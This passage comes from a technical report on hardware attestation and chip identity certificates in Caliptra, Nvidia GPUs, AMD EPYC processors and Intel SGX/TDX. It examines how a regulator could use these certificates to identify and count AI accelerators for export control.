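Field entropy is also limited to 32 bytes of fuses, which the specification divides into two or four slots, depending on the revision. If the first owner uses all the slots, a second-hand buyer may be unable to create a fresh LDevID, although the existing keys still work. Owners don't have to use field entropy.

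For a regulator, the IDevID is the more useful of the two, because the owner can't change it and it survives a sale. The LDevID mainly protects the owner. An owner can also have its own certificate authority sign the IDevID or the LDevID, so the design allows a second signature besides the vendor's. The first alias certificate contains a hash that covers the owner's firmware-signing key. This hash is close to a record of ownership, but it identifies whoever controls the firmware, who may not be the legal owner.

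### What version 2 adds

In version 1, Caliptra mainly recorded and reported firmware measurements. The rest of the chip started its own firmware and sent the measurements to Caliptra, so a compromised part of the chip could send false ones. Version 2 keeps this arrangement as an option called passive mode. It also adds a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and checks and authorises other firmware before it runs.

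At each level of the chain, Version 2 also derives a second key pair and certifies it alongside the conventional one. The second pair is for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. This matters because nobody can replace the IDevID if a quantum computer breaks its conventional key. By Kelly's count, the ML-DSA accelerator takes up almost a third of all the gates.

Caliptra 2.1, from October 2025, added quantum-resistant key exchange. It also added a system that Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to manage encryption keys in storage drives.

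### Which chips contain Caliptra

There is little public evidence of finished chips that contain Caliptra. Bryankel wrote in October 2025 that Caliptra had seen "broad adoption", but didn't name a chip that used it. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) didn't name one either when it announced version 2.1 the same week.

The clearest example is the ASPEED AST2700, a chip that lets administrators manage a server remotely. ServeTheHome showed one on a circuit board and listed Caliptra among its features. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide* for developers also describes the chip as having a Caliptra root of trust. These sources show that the chip exists, but not how many servers use it.

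Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its TCU family of server security chips. It has demonstrated the combination on cloud platforms with AMD's Genoa and Turin server processors. Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, so the demonstration is not evidence that AMD's processors contain it. StorageNewsletter (2024) reported that the ScaleFlux FC5116, which is known only from an announcement, was the first SSD controller with Caliptra.

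None of these products is a GPU or a server CPU. The June 2026 data sheet for BlueField-4 (Nvidia, 2026) lists secure boot with a hardware root of trust and SPDM attestation among its security features, but not Caliptra. Microsoft put a security chip of its own design in all new Azure servers in 2025, but the chip Kelly described is the Azure Integrated HSM, a separate product from Caliptra.

The release of OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, is better documented than Caliptra's. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) names Nuvoton as the manufacturer and says the chip is in Chromebooks already on sale. A regulator who wanted to identify AI accelerators today would have to rely on the makers' own roots of trust, because Caliptra's backers have not yet named an accelerator that ships with it.

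### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design, boot code and firmware, along with its tests and their results. For example, an outsider can confirm that the boot code erases the IDevID private key before it loads any firmware. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design in August and September 2023, and the firm's report (NCC Group, 2023) includes findings on the boot code. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells tools for checking chip designs, has since disclosed some results of its own analysis. Outsiders have far less information about Nvidia's GPUs, whose security system is proprietary.

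The published design doesn't show what a factory made, and Levine found no test of a finished chip that could settle the question. Slides from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) show that each chipmaker adds its own fuses, memory and source of random noise to the shared design. If the noise were predictable, an attacker might guess a UDS that the chip had generated itself, and nobody could discover this flaw by reading the public code. Caliptra's threat model also excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip's package. A cloud customer may accept that risk, but a regulator has to consider owners who possess the chip and have years to work on it.

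The certificate authority isn't open either. The CHIPS Alliance's specification doesn't cover factory security, and each vendor runs its own authority. An employee with access to the authority could certify a key made on a laptop, and a verifier couldn't tell that certificate from a real chip's. To find such a certificate, an outsider would need the vendor's records of which certificates it had signed and which chips it had made.

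## What does an Nvidia GPU's certificate chain prove?

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs have permanent identity keys, which Nvidia certifies at the factory. If a GPU's certificate chain and its signed report both pass, the verifier knows that Nvidia certified this individual GPU, that the report is fresh, and that the GPU started with approved firmware. For Hopper GPUs such as the H100, however, Nvidia documents the check only in confidential-computing mode, so owners who run H100s without that mode have no documented way to use the certificates.

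Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who worked out how it operates using a server with eight H100s. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver to log its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted the functions that fetch certificates and reports, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and other public material. They could read the certificates and reports directly, but had to infer what happens inside the GPU. They tested one GPU at a time because confidential computing on their server didn't yet support several together.

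### The five certificates

| Certificate | What it covers | Signed with | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | Device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's permanent key | Provisioner's key | GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | Model authority's key | Driver |
| Model | The authority for a GPU model | Root key | Driver |
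| Root | Nvidia's highest authority | Root key | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The GPU supplies only the two certificates specific to it. The driver, the software that lets a computer use the GPU, supplies the other three. This is safe for the provisioner and model certificates even if an attacker controls the driver, because changing either one would invalidate a signature.

An attacker who controls the driver could supply a self-signed root certificate in Nvidia's name. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's verifier therefore replaces the driver's root certificate with a local copy, so a chain built on a false root fails verification.

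The local copy comes with Nvidia's attestation software. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to reinstall the software if the file is missing. A customer who downloads a tampered version of the software could therefore trust the wrong root. The software rejects any chain that doesn't contain exactly five certificates.

The GPU's identity doesn't expire in practice. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs in which the certificate chain is valid until 31 December 9999, the same date that Caliptra uses. To withdraw a GPU's identity, Nvidia has to revoke a certificate.

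### From the fused key to the attestation key

The identity key in the GPU's fuses certifies a separate attestation key, which the GPU derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware:

(*sk*, *pk*) = KeyGen(F(fused secret, firmware measurements))

Gu and colleagues don't specify the function F, but, as in DICE, a change to the measured firmware gives the GPU a new attestation key. The attestation certificate contains a firmware identifier, which the verifier compares with the one in the attestation report.

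Some of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver. When the driver starts an H100, it loads two firmware images into the computer's memory and sends the GPU the first image's location, hash and signature. The GPU copies the image and runs it only if Nvidia's signature is valid. That firmware then checks and starts the second image.

An owner could therefore change a GPU's attestation key by updating the driver, if the new version includes different measured firmware. If an agency registered the attestation key before the update, its record may no longer match, even though the chip is the same. The device identity key is permanent, so a chip registry should record that key instead.

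### Which processor makes the report?

Three small processors inside the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and communicates with the driver, and the Secure Processor (SEC2) handles tasks specific to confidential computing.

Nvidia's accounts differ on which of the GPU's processors produces the attestation report. In a 2023 conference talk, the presenters said the FSP does. In its patents, Nvidia says SEC2 does, and Gu and colleagues conclude from the patents that only SEC2 can access the identity key. They also link the device identity certificate to the GSP's permanent boot code. In the post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum traced the driver's request for signed measurements to the GSP. The GSP may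 pass the request to another processor, but outsiders can't see that exchange.

The team consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security, since a customer has to trust both. They suggest that Nvidia moved the work from one to the other as the design developed. Their view on security is reasonable for a customer who trusts the whole GPU. The uncertainty about which processor does the work matters more if someone finds a flaw in one of them, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the flaw exposes the identity key.

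### The report and its reference values

Once the certificate chain passes its checks, the verifier requests the report. It contains 64 measurement records, each with a format label, a size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

The verifier uses these two versions to look up Nvidia's reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). Drivers and VBIOS versions have separate files. The service that distributes the files is public, and the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* gives a command for listing its contents. One entry, NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, is for version 535.104.05 of the driver on Hopper's GH100 chip.

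Each manifest has its own certificate chain, and the verifier again uses a local copy of the root. It combines the reference values from both manifests and compares them with the report. If any record doesn't match an allowed value, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier also queries Nvidia to check whether it has revoked any certificate in the GPU's chain or the manifests' chains. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check a certificate's status. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the signed response is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A sample response from September 2024 is valid for one day.

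If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in a GPU's chain, it recommends that the owner stop using the device or software and get a replacement. But revocation does not switch the GPU off. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU can't run a customer's programs until the customer or their management software sets it to "ready", which doesn't happen automatically after a successful check. Outside that mode, the GPU doesn't need this step. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of a smuggled GPU, the GPU would fail future checks, but an owner who never ran one could keep using it.

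Nvidia can also change which GPUs pass by changing the rules of its service, even if the GPUs themselves stay the same. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the service used to accept some pre-release drivers whose reference-value certificates Nvidia had put on hold. Since December 2024, GPUs with those drivers have failed unless the customer asks the service to allow them.

### What the results contain about identity

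Nvidia's cloud verifier is the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nvidia launched it for the H100 in July 2023 and added Blackwell support in January 2025. NRAS returns results as Entity Attestation Tokens, which follow an internet standard for signed statements about devices, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the format. One token gives the overall result, and a separate token for each GPU or switch gives the details.

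Each token consists of named claims. The most useful ones for identity appear below, with values from Intel's Blackwell sample:

| Claim | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| ueid | Identifier of the individual GPU | A 48-digit number |
| hwmodel | Hardware model | GB100 |
| oemid | Firmware manufacturer | 5703 |
| Certificate status | Valid, expired, invalid or revoked | Valid |
| OCSP status | Good, revoked or unknown | Good |
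| dbgstat | Whether debug facilities are on | Disabled |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | True |

The ueid is the obvious identifier to record in a registry, but it may not match the numbers that owners already have. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines it only as a "Universal Entity Id" and doesn't relate it to the serial number on the board. The first version of the claims also included the GPU's UUID, which owners can read with nvidia-smi, but versions 2 and 3 leave it out. A regulator with a sales list of serial numbers would therefore need to get the matching ueids from Nvidia or from owners, and a dishonest owner could pair the numbers wrongly.

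The hwmodel claim may be too coarse for export rules. GB100 is the name of a chip design, while Nvidia sells products under names such as B100 and B200. If the claim always contains the design name, it can't be used to distinguish between products that share a design. Checking compliance with a licence that covers only one of those products would then require another source, such as Nvidia's sales records.

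The debug claim affects how far a verifier can trust the rest of the report. Debug facilities let developers examine a GPU while it runs, so a verifier protecting private data would normally reject a GPU that has them on. Turning them on doesn't change which GPU it is, so a regulator who only wants to count chips could still record its identity and ask the owner why debugging was on.

In the list of claims, Nvidia defines the architecture check as a test for Hopper or Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Intel's Blackwell sample also passes this check, so the definition is evidently out of date. The definition also isn't good evidence that Ampere GPUs such as the A100 have certified identities, because Gu and colleagues say Nvidia's confidential computing began with Hopper.

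None of the claims gives the GPU's owner, its export licence or its location.

### A repaired GPU that fails the check

A genuine Nvidia GPU can fail attestation after Nvidia's own repair procedure. Some Hopper GPUs develop faults in their high-bandwidth memory (HBM3), the fast memory packaged with the processor. Nvidia's repair permanently turns off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the GPU. The repair takes place during the tests that precede a return to the manufacturer, and it lets the owner keep using the GPU.

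The repair changes the hardware configuration, which changes some of the values in the attestation report. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as legitimate, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation with a measurement mismatch. Nvidia listed five affected driver versions and told owners to update.

The GPU was the same chip throughout. The failure came from the comparison with reference values, and the advisory doesn't mention any problem with the certificates. The verifier could still identify the GPU, but the overall check would fail. A registry that recorded only pass or fail might list the GPU as missing or suspect.

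In its troubleshooting guide, Nvidia recommends replacing a system if the mismatch persists in production mode with supported software, so an owner who had not seen the memory advisory might replace a working GPU.

A regulator should doubt whether a chip is genuine if its device certificate is invalid, but should ask the owner to explain a mismatched measurement. The repair also gives dishonest owners a plausible excuse for a mismatch, but the regulator can test that excuse by asking them to install the corrected driver and rerun the check.

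### Who can run the check

Customers don't have to use Nvidia's cloud verifier, but every documented alternative still depends on Nvidia.

| Method | Who judges the GPU's report | What Nvidia still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | Nvidia | The whole service |
| Nvidia's local verifier | The customer | Software, reference values and certificate status |
| Intel Trust Authority | Nvidia, while Intel judges the CPU's report | The whole GPU check |
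| Intel Trust Authority with a local verifier | Intel | Reference values and certificate status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer | Access by agreement, and data for the cache |

NRAS is the simplest option because the customer only sends the evidence and reads the result. It also lets Nvidia see who is checking which GPU. Nvidia states in its *Introduction* to the service that it collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and it promises to delete them when it no longer needs them to run, secure or debug the service. These records could interest a regulator, but an IP address is weak evidence of a GPU's location.

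The local verifier compares the report with the reference values on the customer's machine. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the machine still contacts Nvidia's services for the reference values and certificate status. A status request contains an identifier for the certificate, so even a local check can reveal to Nvidia which GPU the customer is checking.

This makes the local verifier awkward for a site without an internet connection, although Nvidia's *Deployment Guide* recommends local verification there. The customer could load saved reference values from a file, but the certificate status would go out of date. Trust Outpost, described in Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, suits such a site better because it stores both the reference values and the certificate status on the customer's premises. However, customers can get it only by agreement with Nvidia,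 and if a status response is valid for only a day, they would have to refresh the stored data often.

Intel Trust Authority is a verification service for Intel's confidential-computing processors that can also cover Nvidia GPUs. A single request can cover a protected virtual machine and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPUs' reports to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). It then checks Nvidia's signature on the reply and puts the results in a token that Intel signs. The token therefore contains Nvidia's assessment of the GPUs, and Intel confirms only that the assessment came from Nvidia. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token.

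Intel can also use a local verifier instead of forwarding the GPU reports. Intel then makes the comparison itself, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. This reduces the customer's exposure to an outage at NRAS, but it doesn't give the customer an independent source of information about which firmware or certificates to trust.

Nvidia also controls access to these services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 it would slow down requests from users without an access key, which requires an account. In its deployment guide, Nvidia describes keys as optional for now but plans to require them for production use. Its licence terms allow users without an enterprise licence to use the services only to develop a confidential-computing service. Read literally, these terms wouldn't cover a government inspector, who would need separate permission.

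A regulator that wanted only to identify GPUs would not need the reference values. Once it had Nvidia's root certificate, it could use its own software to check a GPU's certificate chain and the signature on a fresh report. It would still need Nvidia's revocation data to find out about stolen keys, and it would have to reject firmware versions from which an attacker might have extracted an attestation key.

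### Ordinary fleets and the difference between generations

In confidential-computing mode, checking a single Blackwell GPU is the same as checking a Hopper GPU. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same software, steps and claims for both. The checks differ in normal mode, which customers use when they don't need to hide data from the machine's operator.

Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in 2026, brings the identity check to these GPUs. Nvidia offers this monitoring service for large GPU fleets free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine, and it sends data on faults, temperature, power and use to Nvidia's cloud service.

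The service also checks the integrity of the GPUs every day or whenever the customer asks. The agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to NRAS. NRAS compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail result, which the customer sees on a dashboard. The customer can also download a report that lists the fleet and the status of each GPU.

Nvidia supports Fleet Intelligence monitoring on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent's current installation instructions, Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, likewise list Hopper as supported without attestation, and limit attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs on systems outside confidential-computing mode.

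Neither document gives a reason. Hopper GPUs have the necessary keys, since they use them in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's general attestation software has a procedure for GPUs outside that mode, but Nvidia specifies only "a supported NVIDIA GPU" and doesn't name the generations. A firmware update might extend the check to Hopper, or the hardware might prevent it.

For now, an inspector who wanted a documented check of an ordinary H100 would have to ask the owner to switch it to confidential-computing mode. The switch requires a GPU reset, which stops any work running on it. The server also needs an AMD or Intel processor that can run protected virtual machines, with the right software installed. An owner might accept this once, to enter each GPU in a registry, but monthly checks would interrupt the GPU's work every month.

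Blackwell fleets are much easier to check. The agent doesn't change the machine's configuration, and it also warns owners about failing hardware, which gives them their own reason to run it. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so owners can see what data it sends. A regulator could ask owners to share the integrity reports that the service already produces.

Such a report would cover only the machines the customer had enrolled. An owner with 1,000 GPUs could install the agent on 900, and all 900 could pass every day. The regulator would need Nvidia's sales records, or another list of which GPUs the owner should have, to notice the other 100. Enrolment also doesn't prove ownership, since cloud tenants can use the service on GPUs they rent.

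### Other Nvidia parts with certificates

Nvidia has built similar identities into much of the equipment around its GPUs. It calls the certificate system behind them Nvidia Device Identity Services. The parts include:

- **Network cards.** Nvidia documents attestation for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, as well as BlueField-3.
- **NVLink switches.** These chips connect GPUs to one another. According to Nvidia's *Releases* for the status service, it has covered the switches' device certificates since August 2024. The newer NVLink 6 switch chip also supports attestation.
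- **Vera Rubin switch trays.** In Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, the company publishes a separate root for platform identities. Below it are an authority for these trays and four numbered authorities, which are probably the factory authorities that certify the trays' TPM keys.

An inspector could use information about the connections between devices to see whether certified GPUs are in the same server, which their individual certificates don't show. In Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the verifier checks each of a server's eight GPUs and four switches, then tests whether the connections between them match the expected layout. The latest GPU claims can also list the physical links from a GPU to its switches.

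## How does AMD certify individual EPYC processors?

Most EPYC server processors contain a secret from which they derive signing keys, and AMD certifies those keys. AMD creates a new certificate whenever somebody requests one from its public web service, whereas Nvidia issues one lasting certificate for each GPU. A cloud provider can also have its processors sign with a key that AMD has issued to the provider. An outsider who checks such a signature can tell which provider's machine produced it, but can't identify the individual machine.

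The signatures are part of SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), AMD's main technology for confidential computing. SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) and protects that memory from tampering by the server's operator. It also lets the virtual machine request a signed attestation report. AMD introduced SEV-SNP with the EPYC 7003 series, codenamed Milan. The cheaper EPYC 4004 and 4005 series and the Ryzen processors don't have SEV-SNP.

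### Three levels of keys

The chain in AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) has three levels:

| Key | Signature algorithm | What it signs | Certificate valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD root key (ARK) | RSA, 4096 bits | Its own certificate and the ASK's | 25 years |
| AMD SEV key (ASK) | RSA, 4096 bits | VCEK certificates for one product | 25 years |
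| Versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK) | ECDSA, on the P-384 curve | Attestation reports | 7 years |

Milan and its successors, Genoa and Turin, each have their own ARK and ASK. Siena, a smaller relative of Genoa, uses Genoa's. A verifier for a fleet that mixes generations therefore needs several AMD root certificates.

Unlike a TPM's permanent endorsement key, the VCEK signs reports itself, and it changes when AMD fixes a security flaw in the processor's firmware.

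### A new key for each set of patch levels

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives two inputs for the VCEK, the chip's own secrets and a TCB version:

VCEK = KeyGen(F(chip secret, TCB version))

AMD doesn't specify the function F there. The TCB version is a list of security patch levels, one for each piece of firmware that the signature depends on. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* lists four. Three are for firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside the EPYC chip: the bootloader, the operating system and the SNP firmware that produces the reports. The fourth is for the microcode, the updatable instructions that control the main processor cores.

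When AMD fixes a security flaw, it raises the level of the affected firmware, and an updated chip derives a different VCEK. As with Caliptra's series of encryption keys, the updated chip can still compute the keys for earlier levels, but older firmware can't compute the keys for later levels. A verifier can therefore exclude chips with a known flaw by refusing signatures from the old keys.

AMD's firmware affects the VCEK only through its patch levels, whereas in DICE a chip's keys depend on a hash of the exact firmware. Two versions of AMD's firmware with the same patch levels therefore produce the same VCEK on the same chip. A verifier who needs to tell them apart has to read the build number in the attestation report.

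The two designs also differ in how a verifier recognises a chip after an update. With AMD's design, the verifier relies on the hardware ID, which AMD puts in the certificates for both the old and new VCEKs. The processor itself signs nothing that links the two keys, because AMD's chain has no equivalent of DICE's permanent identity key.

One chip can have many valid certificates. The microcode level ranges from 0 to 255 and the other three firmware levels from 0 to 127, which allows about 537 million combinations. A real chip uses only the few that match firmware AMD has released. AMD also creates a new certificate for each request, so two certificates for the same key have different dates. A chip registry should record the hardware ID, since both the key and the certificate change.

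The server's operator has some control over which key signs the report. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can install new firmware and tell the chip to keep signing with the VCEK for an earlier set of levels. AMD allows this so that customers have time to fetch new certificates. The report lists both the current and the reported levels, so a verifier can see the difference.

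### What the certificate contains

AMD adds its own fields to the standard certificate format:

| Field | Content | Milan and Genoa | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| structVersion | Layout of the fields | 0 | 1 |
| productName | Product and silicon revision, such as Milan-B0 | Yes | Yes |
| hwID | The chip's hardware ID | 64 bytes | 8 bytes |
| blSPL | Patch level of the bootloader | Yes | Yes |
| teeSPL | Patch level of the Secure Processor's operating system | Yes | Yes |
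| snpSPL | Patch level of the SNP firmware | Yes | Yes |
| ucodeSPL | Patch level of the microcode | Yes | Yes |
| fmcSPL | Patch level of the "FMC" firmware | No | Yes |

FMC probably stands for "first mutable code", as in DICE. Turin also orders the patch levels differently in the report, so a verifier has to identify the product before it can read them.

The shorter hardware ID on Turin is a random number that AMD calls the public serial number. It may help connect a chip's signed identity to its manufacturing history. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service that accepts a public serial number, or a scanned barcode, and returns a signed record of where AMD's suppliers made the chip, including its position on the wafer. AMD lists export violations among the reasons such records are needed. The record covers only manufacture, so a regulator would still have to find out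 who bought the chip.

The service is new. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, the Venice generation will be among the first AMD products with this history, and servers based on it were due in the last quarter of 2026. AMD also lists "Integrated Caliptra", an open-source root of trust, as a feature of Venice. As of August 2026, the current VCEK specification was the January 2025 revision. It lists no product after Turin and doesn't describe how Caliptra's permanent identity key will relate to the VCEK.

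Every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. Revocation lists normally identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so AMD has no ordinary way to single out one processor on its list. AMD could revoke the ASK, but that would invalidate the certificates of every chip in the product line. It could also stop issuing certificates for one hardware ID, but anyone with an earlier certificate could keep using it for up to seven years. To reject a particular chip, a verifier would need its own list of banned hardware IDs.

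### From a report to a checked signature

AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) supplies the certificates. Suppose an agency wants to check a Milan processor in a data centre. The chip ID below comes from an IETF example, and the patch levels are invented.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to a program in a protected virtual machine on the server. The program requests a report from the firmware and supplies the nonce, which the firmware copies into a 64-byte field.
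2. The verifier reads the chip ID, 3ac3fe21…8b006b5d, and the reported TCB version, which is D316000000000004 in hexadecimal. On Milan, the first byte is the microcode level (D3, or 211 in decimal) and the second is the SNP firmware level (16, or 22). The last two bytes are the levels of the operating system (0) and the bootloader (4).
3. The verifier puts these values into a request to the KDS:

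   `vcek/v1/Milan/3ac3fe21…8b006b5d?blSPL=4&teeSPL=0&snpSPL=22&ucodeSPL=211`

4. The KDS creates the VCEK certificate and returns it. If AMD has no chip with that ID, the KDS returns a "not found" error.
5. The verifier downloads Milan's ASK and ARK certificates and the revocation list. It compares the ARK with the copy that the agency obtained beforehand, then checks the RSA signatures on the ASK and VCEK certificates.
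6. The verifier compares the hardware ID and the patch levels in the certificate with those in the report.
7. The verifier uses the VCEK's public key to check the ECDSA signature, which covers the first 672 bytes of the report. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent.

If the verifier read the same TCB version in Turin's order, it would interpret the 4 as the FMC level and read the SNP firmware level as zero. It would then request the wrong certificate, and the signature check would fail on a genuine chip.

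The IETF made its request in April 2025 and left out the patch levels, which the KDS treats as zero. The certificate it received is valid from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2032. Customers can use an existing open-source tool, snpguest, to compare all four patch levels and check the signature. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives instructions for using it.

A match in step 6 doesn't show that the firmware is safe, because the verifier requested a certificate for exactly the levels in the report. The two will agree even if the firmware is years out of date. The IETF describes the levels in the certificate as, in effect, the reference values, but the agency has to decide for itself which levels are too old.

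Step 1 also requires a running virtual machine under SEV-SNP. An operator can read the hardware ID without one, but the chip won't sign that ID. Since October 2024, AMD's firmware specification has also let the hypervisor directly request a report about a virtual machine. In that case the firmware fills the nonce field with zeros, so a verifier can't tell whether the report is new. An inspector who wanted a fresh signature from an ordinary server would have to ask its operator to turn on SEV-SNP and start a small virtual machine.

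### Who can ask, and what AMD learns

Anyone who knows a chip's hardware ID can request its certificate from AMD over the internet. AMD's specification includes no login, and the IETF's example uses a single ordinary web request. A regulator could therefore get a list of hardware IDs from a data-centre owner and check remotely that AMD recognises each one.

Chip IDs alone wouldn't prove that the owner has the chips, because a former owner or anyone who has seen an old report could supply the same IDs. The regulator would also need a fresh signature from each chip.

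The KDS offers no way to list AMD's chips, and guessing IDs is impractical. If AMD had made ten million processors with 8-byte IDs, random guessing would find one about once every 1.8 trillion attempts.

Each certificate request gives AMD the chip's hardware ID and patch levels, the time of the request, and the sender's internet address. AMD doesn't state in the specification whether it keeps this information. Even a complete log would be a poor record of where chips are or how often people check them, because the request may come from a verifier in another country and people can reuse one certificate for years.

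Cloud providers can also request certificates in advance and store them on their servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* explains how to set up a server for this, and faasm's *snpguest*, a version of the tool that AWS uses, can fetch the stored chain from the server's memory. The customer then doesn't contact AMD. An AMD specification also describes fetching certificates for patch levels that AMD hasn't released yet, so that providers can update without waiting for them. But the specification also lists a level above the latest as an error, so a provider would have to test whether this works.

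The KDS certifies a key without contacting the chip. AMD must therefore be able to calculate the key from its own records, so it almost certainly has the chip's secret or something derived from it. AMD describes the KDS as a system of hardware security modules, but an attacker who gained control of it could probably sign reports as any EPYC processor. Chips can avoid this danger by generating their own secrets, as version 2 of Caliptra allows.

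### A key for a whole cloud provider

A cloud provider may not want customers to recognise individual servers. A customer who rented many virtual machines could collect hardware IDs and estimate how many servers the provider has. AMD offers the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK) for providers that prefer a shared identity.

The VLEK doesn't come from the chip's secret. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) explains that AMD keeps a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud provider and product. The provider gets the key onto a server as follows:

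1. The provider contacts the KDS and identifies itself with its own certificate. It sends the server's chip ID and patch levels.
2. The KDS derives the VLEK secret from the provider's seed and the patch levels. It encrypts the result with a transport key that it derives from a secret unique to that chip.
3. The provider loads the encrypted secret into the processor's firmware. Only the intended chip can decrypt it.
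4. The firmware can now sign attestation reports with the VLEK instead of the VCEK.

All 50,000 Milan processors at a provider can sign with the same VLEK if they have the same patch levels. The VLEK certificate chains to the same ARK as a VCEK certificate, but through a separate intermediate key called the ASVK. The VLEK certificate contains the provider's name instead of a hardware ID. A valid signature therefore shows that a genuine AMD processor at that provider produced the report.

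A VLEK shared between servers hides which one signed an attestation report, much as anonymous attestation does in TPMs. However, an attacker who extracted the VLEK from one server could imitate every server that shares it.

AMD learns more from VLEK requests than from VCEK requests, which anyone can make, because a VLEK request links a chip ID to a provider that has identified itself. The provider must make one for each server, and again when the reported patch levels change, because the firmware then deletes the old key. If AMD keeps these requests, it has a fairly current list of which processors each enrolled provider uses. A provider could send the ID of a chip it doesn't have, but it would gain nothing because it couldn't decrypt the reply.

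### Which identity the operator shows

AWS uses both keys. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, a virtual machine on a Dedicated Host, a physical server reserved for one customer, gets reports signed with the chip's VCEK. On shared servers, AWS has customers check a VLEK certificate instead. Reports from the same model of processor can therefore identify either the individual chip or only Amazon's fleet, depending on what the customer has rented.

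The hypervisor has three settings that affect what a verifier can learn. One replaces the chip ID in every report with zeros. Another restricts a particular virtual machine to the VLEK. A third stops the firmware from signing reports, which leaves zeros where the signature should be.

The choice of key and the hiding of the chip ID are separate, so there are four combinations:

| Signing key | Chip ID in report | What a verifier can establish |
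|---|---|---|
| VCEK | Shown | Which chip signed |
| VCEK | Hidden | Which chip signed, but only with a certificate from the operator or an earlier check |
| VLEK | Shown | Which provider's chip signed, with an ID that the signature alone doesn't prove |
| VLEK | Hidden | Which provider's chip signed |

Hiding the ID does little to disguise a chip that still signs with its VCEK. Without the ID, the verifier can't request the chip's certificate from the KDS, but the signature still matches only that chip's key, and the certificate for that key contains the hardware ID.

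A visible chip ID in a VLEK-signed report is useful but weaker evidence of which chip produced the report. Genuine firmware fills in the correct ID, but an attacker with the shared key could insert any ID. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, therefore forbids verifiers from classifying a VLEK-signed report as identifying a chip.

An agency that wanted to count processors would have to require VCEK signatures, perhaps as a condition of an export licence. The operator could refuse, but couldn't pass off a VLEK signature as a VCEK one, because the two need different certificates. If the agency accepted VLEK signatures with hidden IDs, a provider that had declared 1,000 processors could answer all 1,000 challenges from a single server.

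## How does Intel certify SGX and TDX machines?

Intel's certificates identify machines, which may contain one processor or several. In smaller single-socket servers, the certified key belongs to one processor. In larger servers, the processors create shared keys when the machine first starts, and Intel certifies a signing key derived from them. A verifier can recognise such a server each time it sends a signed response, but can't tell from its certificate which processors are inside. The owner can also give the same processors a new identity by resetting the server.

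The certificates support two kinds of confidential computing. SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a program, called an enclave, from all other software on the machine. TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. Intel calls a signed attestation report from either one a quote. Intel's Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP) scheme lets parties other than Intel check quotes, using open-source software and a certificate service.

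### From the root certificate to the quote

Intel (2020) specifies three levels of certificates. The root certificate is valid until the end of 2049. The root key signs certificates for two intermediate authorities, the Processor CA for single-socket machines and the Platform CA for multi-socket machines. These certificates are valid for about 15 years. One of the two authorities signs a certificate for the machine's provisioning certification key (PCK), and that certificate is valid for about seven years. SGX and TDX share the same root, so a verifier needs only one Intel root certificate, while AMD has a separate root for almost every generation.

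The PCK depends on a secret root key and on the machine's security patch levels:

PCK = KeyGen(F(provisioning root key, patch levels))

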